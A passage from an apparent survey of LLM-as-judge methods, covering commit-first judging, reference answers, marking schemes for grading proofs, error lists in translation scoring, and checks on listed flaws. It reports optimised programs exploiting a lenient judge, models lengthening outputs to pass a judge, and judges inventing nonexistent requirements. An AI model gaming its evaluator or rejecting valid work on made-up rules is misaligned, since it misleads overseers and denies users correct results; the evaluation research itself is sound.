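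Gozel then tested one of these configurations, the G-Eval metric from the DeepEval framework, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks in 12 rounds of eight. Each program's score was the average of its pass rate on a set of visible tests and the judge's score. The two highest-scoring programs in each round became the starting point for the next. Gozel counted a program as wrongly rewarded if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests, which played no part in the selection.

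On two tasks, nearly every program was correct from the start and no problem appeared. The other two tasks had opposite results. Gozel ran each version twice, with 96 programs per run.

| Task | Wrongly rewarded, ordinary judge | Wrongly rewarded, commit-first judge | Judge's own attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

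The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) share an endpoint, so they should become (1, 3). The intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) don't touch and should stay separate. A correct program goes through the intervals in order and merges two of them if the second starts no later than the first ends. The winning program instead used the condition `current_start <= last_end + 1`. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), this condition holds because 3 is equal to 2 + 1, so the program returns (1, 4), which wrongly includes everything between 2 and 3.

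The visible tests couldn't catch the bug because they contained no case in which the right and wrong conditions give different results. The judge found the faulty line and correctly described what it does, but then gave this as a reason for a perfect score. A later step that checked only whether the judge had read the code carefully would have found nothing wrong, since the mistake was in how the judge interpreted "touching".

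In the commit-first version, the judge wrote its own solution before any scoring began, and Gozel compared the programs with that solution. On the interval task, the judge's solution was correct and the problem disappeared. On the duration task, its solution wrongly accepted badly formed text, and the selection process then favoured programs with the same mistake. One run mostly recovered by the last round, with programs passing 96% of the hidden tests on average. In the other, programs ended at 67%, exactly the same as the judge's solution, although their average score was 0.99. With the ordinary judge, both runs had ended with fully correct programs.

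Gozel proposes a cheap way to check in advance whether commit-first judging is safe. The judge solves each task three times, and its solutions are run against tests it hasn't seen. For four tasks this took 12 calls and cost about 15 pence with Opus 4.8. The last column of the table shows the results. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times. As an ordinary judge it wrongly rewarded only 4 of 96 programs, though Gozel ran this only once.

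The test gave a clear warning about the duration task, but it explains the success on the intervals task less convincingly. Opus 4.8 solved the intervals task only once in three attempts. If that were its true success rate, it would produce a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine. The success may therefore be partly luck, and three attempts are too few to tell. The test also needs trusted checks for the tasks it covers, and anyone who has those could use them instead of a judge. It makes sense mainly for a sample of tasks that represents many others, but Gozel's results suggest that a judge's ability can vary a lot between tasks. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, presents the experiment as a demonstration rather than a survey.

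### Does the preparation help, or the extra information?

A judge that prepares an answer also uses more computation and may see more information. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, separated these effects better than either Zhou or Gozel. They studied AI agents that act by calling functions, for example to book a rental car. Each call contains values, such as the car's ID, and the judge has to decide whether a value is right. Before the judge saw the proposed value, a separate call to a model read the agent's full history and wrote down the value it expected and where that value came from. The judge then received this note as a reference answer.

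Their measure was AUROC, the chance that the judge gives a random correct value a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gets 50%. In the most useful comparison, Qwen3.8-27B both wrote the note and acted as the judge, with the full history available in both roles. The judge scored 85.5% with neither a note nor extended reasoning, 90.3% with extended reasoning alone, and 96.0% with the note alone. With both, its score was slightly lower, at 94.7%.

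The 90.3% and 96.0% results come from nearly matched conditions. In both, the same model had the same information and reasoned at length once, either while judging or while writing the note. The gain of almost six points therefore comes mainly from writing out the expected answer in a separate step.

Hiding the proposed value from the writer mattered less. When the writer could see it, results averaged over four judges were 2.7 points better on one benchmark and 2.6 and 0.8 points worse on the other two. On the benchmark where results improved, the writer copied wrong values in 6.6% of cases instead of 1.1%, but seeing the value presumably also helped it work out what the judge needed to check. Like Zhou's experiment, this suggests that writing down an expected answer matters more than hiding the response.

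The note was much less useful when its writer lacked information. When the writer saw only the shortened history that an ordinary judge would receive, the judge's AUROC fell from 95.1% to 85.5%. Judges that wrote their own expected value from the shortened history gained at most three points over having no reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found something similar with simpler references. In that study, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed better with human annotators than GPT-4o did, because it had better reference answers.

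A wrong reference can make judges much less accurate. Ma and colleagues took notes that named the correct value and changed only that value to a wrong one. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the share of correct values that judges accepted then fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and the share of wrong values they accepted rose by 20 to 58 points. The judges had got many of these cases right without a reference but followed the wrong note when given one, as also happened in Gozel's duration task.

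### Writing down what a good response would do

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but the judge can still plan what to look for. Branch-Solve-Merge (2023) used one call to list criteria suited to the question, further calls to assess the response on each criterion, and a last call to combine the results. EvalPlanner (2025) trained a judge to write an evaluation plan, carry it out and reach a verdict in one continuous piece of reasoning, instead of relying on a series of prompts.

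*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) brought back the separate step and tested it on agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The judge first saw only the task and the opening screenshot, and described what an agent should do. A second call then assessed what the agent had done, with this description in the prompt. For example, one agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched for the product and bought the first result. Ordinary judges accepted this, but a judge that had first written that the agent should sort or compare prices was likely to notice the missing step.

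The main problem with ordinary judges was leniency. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, a judge that reasoned step by step recognised only 47% of failures. A majority vote over several runs recognised 48%, and extended reasoning recognised 55%. When the judge described good behaviour first, it recognised 71%, and overall accuracy rose from 65% to 76%. More calls alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because voting also used more calls and barely helped.

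The judge also accepted fewer of the successful agents, 84% instead of 90%. Andrade and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the benchmark's checks, which can pass an agent that bought the right product by luck. GPT-5, a stronger judge, gained less. Its accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, and the share of failures it recognised rose from 78% to 87%.

### Building a marking scheme from reference solutions

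An incorrect mathematical proof can still deserve partial credit. To grade it, the judge has to assess how much progress the proof makes toward a solution, and the judge's own solution may not help much because the proof may take a different approach. RefGrader, a system for grading competition proofs by Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), therefore collects several correct solutions to each problem and builds a marking scheme from the one most similar to the proof. Each of its five steps is a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

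1. **Group the reference solutions.** The model sorts solutions from an online mathematics forum by their main ideas, and keeps the clearest one from each group.
2. **Find the closest match.** It extracts the main ideas of the proof it has to grade, and picks the group that shares the longest run of opening ideas with it.
3. **Analyse the reference.** It breaks the matching solution into two to five main ideas and the smaller steps needed to carry out each one.
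4. **Write the marking scheme.** It divides seven points among the main ideas and sets deductions for missing or faulty smaller steps.
5. **Grade the proof.** It looks for errors, including contradictions with the reference, and applies the marking scheme.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't use the proof, so their results can be reused for every later proof of the same problem. Once a scheme exists for each group of solutions, grading a new proof takes only two calls. The proof also can't affect what a scheme contains, only which scheme the model uses.

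Mahdavi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of proofs written by language models. One set came from MathArena, which publishes human grades for attempts at the 2025 International and US Mathematical Olympiads. The other had 90 proofs of problems from past Olympiad shortlists. All grades were on a scale from 0 to 7, some after conversion. Besides the basic marking scheme, they tried one that gave more points for ideas that are hard to think of, one that gave points for reaching intermediate results, and a combination of the two.

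| Version | Mean absolute error, MathArena | Correlation, MathArena | Mean absolute error, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.66 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Basic marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.73 | 1.26 |
| Points by difficulty of idea | 1.33 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| Points by intermediate results | 1.26 | not reported | 1.20 |
| Difficulty and intermediate results combined | 1.50 | 0.76 | 1.36 |

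The fall from 2.32 to 1.26 overstates what the steps contributed, because the single-call grader had no reference solution. The version with a reference but no marking scheme is a better baseline. On MathArena, adding the reference alone reduced the error by only 0.05 points, so most of the gain appeared in the versions with a marking scheme. However, those versions also used a much more detailed grading prompt, which required the model to check the proof's structure, classify each error, and trace which later claims depended on it. No version used this prompt with a reference but without a marking scheme, so some of the gain may have come from the prompt.

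The single-call grader was also very lenient, almost never giving fewer than three points, even to proofs that deserved none. Its average error on MathArena was larger than the roughly 1.87 points that would result from giving every proof the average grade. Adding the basic marking scheme cut the error by a third, but the correlation with human grades rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. The scheme therefore improved the level of the grades much more than their order. Adjusting the grader's scores with a few human-graded examples might have brought some of the same improvement more cheaply, but Mahdavi and colleagues did not test this. Giving more points to difficult ideas also improved the order, raising the correlation to 0.79.

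Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether extra computation could explain the gain by running the graders repeatedly on the shortlist proofs and averaging the grades. Averaging did not consistently improve the single-call grader, as one would expect if most of its error was steady leniency. Combining four different versions of RefGrader helped a little, reducing the error on the shortlist proofs to 1.11.

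The prompt for the matching step requires the model to choose one of the existing groups, even if the proof takes a route that none of them contains. The final grader may accept an alternative route, but its instructions are to give no credit for an incomplete alternative idea, even if the central insight is correct. A promising but unfinished proof with an original approach could therefore get too few points. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report results for such proofs separately.

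### Tasks with many good answers

Preparing an answer in advance is least useful when good responses can differ widely. Writing its own poem first doesn't help a judge determine whether another poem is good, and if the judge then rewards similarity to its own, it will penalize originality. Zhou restricts the commit-first method to tasks whose final answers can match exactly, and leaves committed criteria for open-ended tasks to future work.

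Whether a reference helps is less obvious for summaries, which can be factually wrong but have no single correct wording. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. When the judges could see the article, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain. Judges that saw only the reference summary did no better than judges that saw neither, although a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

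A likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge comparing them can mistake a difference for an error. In the Minecraft example, a prepared summary of the story's setting might lead the judge to fault an answer for leaving out a minor detail. With a short list of requirements, such as naming the game and describing the kingdom, the judge would catch the real omission and leave the writer free to choose the rest. Such a list works only if people broadly agree on the requirements. When they disagree, a marking scheme written by the judge can make its verdicts more consistent, but only because it applies one set of preferences to every response.

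## Listing the flaws first, then scoring the whole response

In many procedures, one model call lists the flaws in a response, and a later step turns the list into a score. The approach comes from machine translation, where human evaluators listed errors before language models did.

### Error lists in translation

Professional evaluators of machine translation often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they mark each stretch of text that contains an error and record the error's category and severity. A formula, rather than the evaluator, then computes the score. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Devil is in the Errors* that any score depends on noticing errors anyway, that people who only have to supply a number tend to give rushed and noisy ones, and that it is hard to find out why a bare number is wrong.

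Language models used to evaluate translations at first gave only a score. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT models to score each translation directly, a method they called GEMBA. It ranked translation systems better than any existing metric but was much less reliable on individual sentences. Within the year, three papers had language models list errors instead.

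One of them used two calls. In the method of Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the first call lists major and minor errors and the second call counts them. The score is then

score = −(*w* × number of major errors) − (number of minor errors)

where *w* is the number of minor errors that one major error is worth. Lu and colleagues measured how often a judge put two translation systems in the same order as human evaluators did.

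| Judge | Direct score | List and count in one call | List, then count in a second call | List in one call, count with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7% | 60.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1% | 56.9% | 85.4% | 85.0% |

The second call produces a large gain, but a few lines of pattern-matching code do nearly as well, as the last column shows. The gain therefore didn't come from a second look at the translation. These models were probably bad at listing errors and counting them in the same output, and taking the counting away solved the problem. The list helped less on individual sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points over direct scoring, depending on the language pair, and still fell short of the best metrics trained on human ratings.

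Kocmi and Federmann then simplified the method in *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), which uses a single prompt with the same three worked examples for every language pair. With GPT-4, it ordered 96.5% of system pairs correctly on the unseen data of that year's WMT competition for translation metrics, the highest figure of any entry. That comparison didn't include direct scoring by GPT-4. On an older data set that did, listing errors made little difference to how accurately either of two models ranked systems. GPT-4 reached 89.4% by listing errors, and 89.8% and 87.6% in two versions of direct scoring. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 86.5% by listing errors, and 86.9% and 86.5% by scoring directly.

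AutoMQM, from Fernandes and colleagues, also uses one call and computes the score with a formula that subtracts roughly five points for a major error and one for a minor error. With Google's PaLM-2 models, it beat direct scoring on individual sentences, especially with the larger models, and the text it marked as wrong included more than half of the words in major errors. The improvement over direct scoring thus depended on the prompt, the model and whether the task was to rank systems or sentences. All of these models are now several generations old.

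### What goes into the list

The flaw list in the Minecraft example had four fields: location, type, severity and evidence. Each raises its own difficulties.

It is harder to mark the location of a missing word than of a wrong one. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adds an explanation to every error in the GEMBA-MQM prompt. In one of its worked examples, a German translation leaves out the phrase "the account holder". The location field is empty, so only the explanation identifies the error. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) has a neater solution for judging how-to instructions. Its judge links each flaw to one or two numbered steps in the response, in a reference procedure, or in both, so it can mark an omission by citing the reference step that the response lacks.

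A list of error types helps the judge look for different kinds of flaws, but it can also lead the judge to report flaws that aren't there. An early version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt included "locale convention", a category for errors such as a wrongly formatted date. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it reported in this category. It even flagged "16.50 Euros" in a correct translation from Czech, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the other half disappeared. The change raised the accuracy of system rankings from 81.3% to 83.0% on Czech and German texts, but lowered it from 89.8% to 86.5% on the older WMT data.

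The types of flaw also have to suit the task. Mahdavi and colleagues had human evaluators mark fallacies in mathematical proofs, such as circular reasoning, invented facts and generalising from a few examples. These types would not help in judging a translation.

Severity ratings work best when the prompt defines each level by the error's consequences. In GEMBA-MQM, a critical error prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major error disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning clear, and a minor error does neither. The How2Everything prompt adds contrasting examples. Soaking lentils for 30 minutes instead of eight hours is a critical failure, but sitting with both feet on the floor during a meditation exercise is acceptable even if the reference says to sit cross-legged. The prompt also has the judge return an empty list if it finds no critical failures. Without that option, the judge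 has to make one up when the response has none.

The second call needs the task, the complete response, the flaw list and any reference answer or marking scheme. Sending only the list would save tokens, but the judge couldn't correct severity ratings or credit the response's strengths. A designer also has to decide whether to pass on the first call's overall verdict. Including it gives the second call more information but may make it less likely to disagree.

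### Three ways to turn flaws into a score

An example in How2Everything shows how much the scoring rule matters. The goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The reference procedure is to notify the other owners of the conditions of sale, wait 30 days in case they want to buy, and then sell to someone else. In a model's five-step answer, a notary drafts the notification, it is sent by letter, and the sale agreement and transfer follow with no waiting period. Chang and colleagues list the missing wait as a critical failure. The other two entries below are invented for illustration.

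| Location | Type | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps 2 and 3 | Omission: no 30-day wait | Critical | Reference step 4 requires it |
| Step 4 | Wrong order: the share changes hands before the other owners can respond | Critical | Reference step 5 comes after the wait |
| Step 1 | Vague: doesn't say that the letter must state the conditions of sale | Minor | Reference step 1 mentions them |

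Kocmi and Federmann describe fixed deductions of 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. Starting from 100, the answer loses 25 points for each of its two critical errors and 1 for its minor error, which leaves 49. But the two critical entries describe the same flaw, and counting it once would give 74.

Under Chang and colleagues' rule, a single critical failure fails the answer, whether or not the list contains the duplicate.

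A second call rereads the answer alongside the list and scores it afresh. It might give 40 because the documents and most of the steps are right and the two critical entries are the same flaw, but that flaw could still make the sale invalid.

Fixed deductions are the easiest to audit. Anyone can recompute the score, and a developer can change the weights later without running the judge again. The exact weights may not matter much, since Lu and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy for every *w* from 5 upwards. But a formula ignores context. An answer with 26 trivial slips would also get 74, although its reader could complete the sale. Long responses tend to collect more deductions because they contain more text. Strengths don't count at all, which is a serious problem for incomplete work. A proof that makes two correct steps and then stops contains no false statement, so its list of errors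 may be almost empty.

A pass-or-fail rule suits tasks in which one mistake ruins the result, and it needs no weights and isn't affected if the same flaw is listed twice. However, a single critical entry fails the response, even if that entry is false. If a judge wrongly found a critical failure in 2% of correct steps, independently for each step, it would fail about 18% of perfect ten-step procedures (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). The rule can also reward length, because adding detail is an easy way to avoid omissions. When Chang and colleagues trained models to pass their judge without controlling length, the models' procedures grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the references, and their scores rose sharply.

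Re-reading the whole response addresses several of these problems, because the judge can credit strengths, merge duplicates, ignore entries that turn out to be wrong, and decide how much each flaw matters in context. But the new score doesn't have to follow from the list. The judge can give a high score despite listing a fatal flaw, and the score doesn't show how much weight each flaw received. The result is still the kind of overall impression the procedure was meant to replace, although a better informed one. Whether the added information is worth a second call has to be tested.

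### ProofBench: the same judges with and without a second step

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) provide an unusually direct test in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. To build their dataset, ProofBench, they took 145 problems from six mathematics competitions and had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that two experts graded independently, the two scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

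Gemini wrote a marking scheme for each problem, based on the reference solution. For one problem from the 2025 US Olympiad, the scheme awards seven points over four stages of the argument. It allows at most five points if the proof of a key lemma is flawed, and at most three if the proof stops after the second stage. Under the general instructions, only the largest deduction applies. Unlike fixed deductions, schemes of this kind credit progress and are designed to avoid deducting points twice for the same flaw.

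The researchers first tested single-pass judges with different materials. They report root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. They computed it over the three proofs of each problem, then averaged over the problems.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.901 | 1.575 | 1.418 | 1.273 |
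| GPT-5 | 1.919 | 1.617 | 1.350 | 1.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.397 | 2.177 | 1.502 | 1.696 |
| o4-mini | 2.276 | 1.858 | 1.636 | 1.816 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.273 | 3.187 | 1.682 | 1.735 |
| GPT-4o | 3.402 | 2.726 | 2.245 | 2.599 |

The 95% confidence intervals for these figures range from ±0.13 to ±0.26. The marking scheme helped every judge a great deal. Adding the reference solution to it helped only o3, made no difference to GPT-5, and gave worse figures for the other four.

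Much of the benefit came when o3 judged incomplete or broken proofs. Without either document, it scored weak proofs 1.7 points higher on average than with both, and strong proofs 0.8 points lower. On one Putnam problem, o3 without the documents called a proof essentially correct and gave it full marks. With both documents, it found that a central inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof one point. The documents therefore helped o3 find flaws as well as weigh them.

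These single-pass judges were already listing flaws, because their prompt requires a score, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors in one output. The score comes first, which is a poor order for GPT-4o because it doesn't reason before it answers, but the order probably matters less for the other five models. ProofBench therefore tests what a separate second call adds to a judge that lists flaws in one call, which is a much harder comparison than most multi-step methods are tested against.

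In the two-step design, the first call decides whether the proof is correct and identifies its key errors. The second call receives that output and scores the proof from 0 to 7. The last column repeats the single-pass result with the marking scheme alone.

| Judge | Single pass, both documents | Two steps | Single pass, marking scheme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.273 ± 0.16 | 1.375 | 1.418 ± 0.17 |
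| o4-mini | 1.816 ± 0.22 | 1.650 | 1.636 ± 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.735 ± 0.22 | 1.708 | 1.682 ± 0.22 |

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues conclude that steps may help weaker judges but not stronger ones. The results fit that conclusion, but all three two-step results lie inside the confidence interval of the single pass. The steps could still have had an effect, because a paired test would be more sensitive and the paper doesn't report one. For o3, five repeated single passes had a standard deviation of only 0.039, so a loss of 0.10 is somewhat more than rerunning the judge would usually produce.

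Prompt length may explain the gain for o4-mini more simply. A single call without the reference solution did as well as the two-step design, with an RMSE of 1.636 against 1.650, and the same was true for DeepSeek-R1. Both models seem to have scored less accurately when the prompt was longer. A stricter instruction in a single pass also reduced o4-mini's RMSE, to 1.718, but raised o3's to 1.420. Changing the wording had about as large an effect as adding the second step. The paper prints its single-pass prompts but not the two-step ones, so wording may also account for part of the difference between the designs.

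A three-stage design did no better. In it, the judge evaluated the proof, criticised its own evaluation, and then gave a final verdict after considering both.

| Judge | RMSE: first evaluation | After reflection | Final verdict | Mean absolute error: first evaluation | After reflection | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.746 | 1.715 | 1.756 | 1.107 | 1.055 | 1.058 |
| o4-mini | 2.313 | 2.362 | 2.352 | 1.400 | 1.433 | 1.424 |

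These RMSEs aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the starting points differ. For example, o3 starts at 1.746 here and at 1.273 in the other tests. Part of the gap probably comes from how the RMSE was calculated. For o4-mini, the mean absolute error is almost the same in both places (1.400 and 1.367), but the RMSE is 0.5 higher here. This would happen if the researchers had pooled all the proofs this time instead of averaging over problems, since pooling can only raise the RMSE. Within the table, the changes are tiny. The clearest trend is that o3 became stricter, as its signed error went from +0.06 to −0.06 to −0.23.

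Simply repeating the single pass worked better. A single o3 pass had an average RMSE of 1.265, and averaging the scores of five passes reduced it to 1.169. Taking the median of the five gave the lowest mean absolute error, 0.926, compared with 0.981 for a typical single pass. The two-step design uses only two calls, but the formula for averaging independent runs suggests that two single passes would have reached an RMSE of about 1.21, well below the two-step design's 1.375. For o3, it was apparently better to use the second call for another independent score than for a re-assessment based on a flaw list.

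The researchers chose the five-run median as their final system, ProofGrader, and used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs it picked an average score of 4.14. The average was 2.48 for proofs picked by a judge that only labelled them correct or incorrect, and always picking the best proof would have given 4.62. ProofGrader's finer scale wasn't its only advantage, because it also used five runs. Still, the result illustrates a weakness of pass-or-fail rules, which can't rank the responses that pass or find the best one when all of them fail.

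### Is the marking scheme the step that matters?

RefGrader, the proof-grading system described earlier, made its large gain over a single-call grader that had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. In ProofBench, giving a marking scheme to a single-pass grader using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that RefGrader uses, cut the mean absolute error from 2.11 to 1.14 points, or by 46%. The best version of RefGrader also reduced the error by 46% compared with its own single-call grader. The exact match is a coincidence, because the proofs and graders were different. But the similar reductions suggest that a single pass with a good scheme can achieve most of RefGrader's gain, and in ProofBench further steps had little or nothing left to add.

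Another research group's grader, ProofAutoGrader from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), has a similar design. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines in one prompt. Its developers consider it a reasonable proxy for experts but used human experts for all their main results.

Writing the marking scheme is itself a step in judging. Gemini wrote the ProofBench schemes in earlier calls, and the judge's prompt depends on them, so even the "single pass" is the end of a longer procedure. The evidence therefore counts only against adding more calls after the judge has begun to read the response. This distinction matters because a person can check a reusable scheme once, before anyone applies it, whereas each response needs its own flaw list, and nobody will check most of those lists. Experts considered about 85% of the ProofBench schemes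 reasonable and of high quality.

A more serious objection is that the experts graded with the same marking schemes the judges received. The judges' scores might therefore reflect what these graders were looking for rather than how good the proofs were. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference solutions and newly written schemes for the same problems.

| Marking scheme given to o3 | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
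|---|---|---|
| None | 1.575 | 1.330 |
| New scheme written by o3 | 1.525 | 1.196 |
| New scheme written by Gemini | 1.467 | 1.156 |
| Scheme that the experts used | 1.273 | 0.964 |

With the new Gemini scheme, which came from the same model and prompt as the original, only about a third of the improvement in RMSE and about half of the improvement in mean absolute error remained. A large part of the benefit in ProofBench therefore comes from sharing the graders' scheme. That advantage is legitimate in an examination with an official scheme, because the judge is supposed to apply the same rules as everyone else. Without an official scheme, the smaller improvement is the realistic one. Extra steps might also help more in that case, but the study tested the two-step design only against a single pass with the original schemes.

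RefGrader partly answers the objection. The people who graded its proofs had not used its automatically written schemes, but those schemes, together with a more detailed grading prompt, still reduced the judge's error. So a scheme can evidently help even if the human graders didn't use it, at least when the judge starts out as lenient as RefGrader's did. The ProofBench labels have another weakness, because the experts could look at an AI-generated judgment while grading. If it influenced them, every AI judge in the study looks somewhat more accurate than it is.

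### Finding a flaw is easier than weighing it

ProofGrader's remaining mistakes suggest that a judge can find the flaws in a response and still give it the wrong score. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs had missed the expert score by two points or more. In some, the judge had noticed a false claim on which the whole argument depended, but treated it as a missing justification and gave partial credit. In others, it was too harsh. It penalised one proof for an abandoned first attempt with wrong equations, even though the second attempt reached a valid solution. When another proof mislabelled a single point in a geometric figure, the judge treated everything that followed as unproven. Sometimes it penalised one error twice, by withholding points for several stages and then applying a deduction as well.

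The judges in ProofBench made these mistakes even though they had the whole proof in view throughout. This casts some doubt on whether a second call that re-reads the whole proof would correct them, though in principle it should be good at that.

University grading shows the same gap. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a language-model system each graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a computer science course, choosing from a fixed set of rubric levels. In the system, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini graded each answer independently and a third copy chose the better result. All three had the instructor's solution and the rubric.

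| Pair of graders | Agreement on solution quality, all parts | Agreement on the last part |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 62.7% | 33.3% |

The two assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but chosen a lower rubric level for it. The boundary between a major and a minor error is partly a matter of judgment, and the model drew it in a different place. It also took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed and for solutions that differed from the instructor's. The study covers one question and one small model, and it doesn't count how many disagreements had each cause. The model's strictness did make its comments useful, though. Thirteen other assistants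 ranked feedback from different sources without knowing who had written it. Where all the options were available, they ranked the model's feedback first in 28 of 81 cases, slightly more often than the graduate assistants' feedback, which came first in 25.

The model in this course was too harsh, while most judges in ProofBench were too lenient, even with a marking scheme. So no general instruction to be stricter or kinder can fix the weighing. The stricter prompt in ProofBench reduced o4-mini's average overscoring from 0.76 to 0.40 points, but it made o3, which had been almost exactly right on average, score proofs 0.30 points too low.

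The pass-or-fail rule in How2Everything avoids most of the weighing by asking only whether any flaw is serious enough to keep the procedure from achieving its goal. Annotators still struggled with this in pilot rounds. Some called every departure from the reference procedure critical, others overlooked obvious failures in fluent text, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.273. After Chang and colleagues improved the training materials and selected the three annotators who understood the task best, alpha rose to 0.593 for whether a procedure contained a critical failure, but it was only 0.307 for where the first failure occurred. A judge's list of flaws can therefore differ from a person's even when both reach the right verdict.

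On the 200 procedures that these annotators labelled, GPT-5's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority 83.0% of the time, while individual annotators matched the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore nearly as good as a trained annotator under the rule. It's unclear how much the list contributed, because there is no matching result for GPT-5 without one. GPT-5 also failed 17.6% of the procedures that the majority had passed, each time listing at least one critical failure that most of the annotators didn't accept.

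## Checking that the listed flaws are real

A flaw check tests whether each listed flaw is real before it can affect the verdict. Judges need this check because an instruction to find flaws implies that there are some, so they may list flaws that aren't there. Without that instruction, judges tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the mistakes made by three small judges were cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

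Some models invent flaws far more often than others. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five models looked for defects in 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B reported a defect in 47% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33%, while o3-mini reported none.

Many invented flaws are violations of requirements that the judge made up. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines 148 database queries that a judge had wrongly rejected. By a rough keyword count, the judge cited a constraint that didn't exist in 58% of its complaints and asked for a limit on the number of rows in 14%. Other false entries come from the output format. In *LEMON* (2026), a judge listed "The magazine issued an apology" as unsupported, then wrote in the same output that the source supported it. The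 entry stayed because the software read only the list.

### How false flaws add up

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, as before, a judge that fails a response for any flaw would reject 33% of perfect responses with 20 checkable claims, up from 18% with ten. A check that removes four in five false alarms cuts the rate per claim to 0.4%, and the judge then rejects about 8% of the perfect 20-claim responses (1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.08).

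But the check will also dismiss some real flaws. Suppose one of the 20 claims is false, the judge flags it 80% of the time, and the check dismisses 15% of real flaws. The false claim is then on the final list only 68% of the time.

| | No flaw check | With flaw check |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect responses rejected | 33% | 8% |
| Responses with one real flaw accepted | 14% | 30% |

The 14% is lower than the 20% of real flaws that the judge misses because the judge sometimes rejects a flawed response for an invented reason. The check prevents most of these accidentally correct rejections. With these numbers, the check improves overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of the responses are perfect.

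In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to grade the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. When false alarms cluster like this, a 2% rate per claim means that far fewer than a third of perfect responses are wrongly marked as flawed. Checking the listed flaws one by one may then be the wrong remedy, because the errors come from a wrong interpretation of the task.

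Repeated runs also accumulate false alarms if a flaw reported in any run fails the response. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on 300 competition proofs. GPT-5-mini read each whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it, in up to seven calls. The share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

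Some of those proofs were wrong, though, even though the dataset labeled them correct. The researchers reviewed proofs that had this label but that the judges had rejected, and sorted the judges' objections.

| Judge | Critical error that the labels had missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

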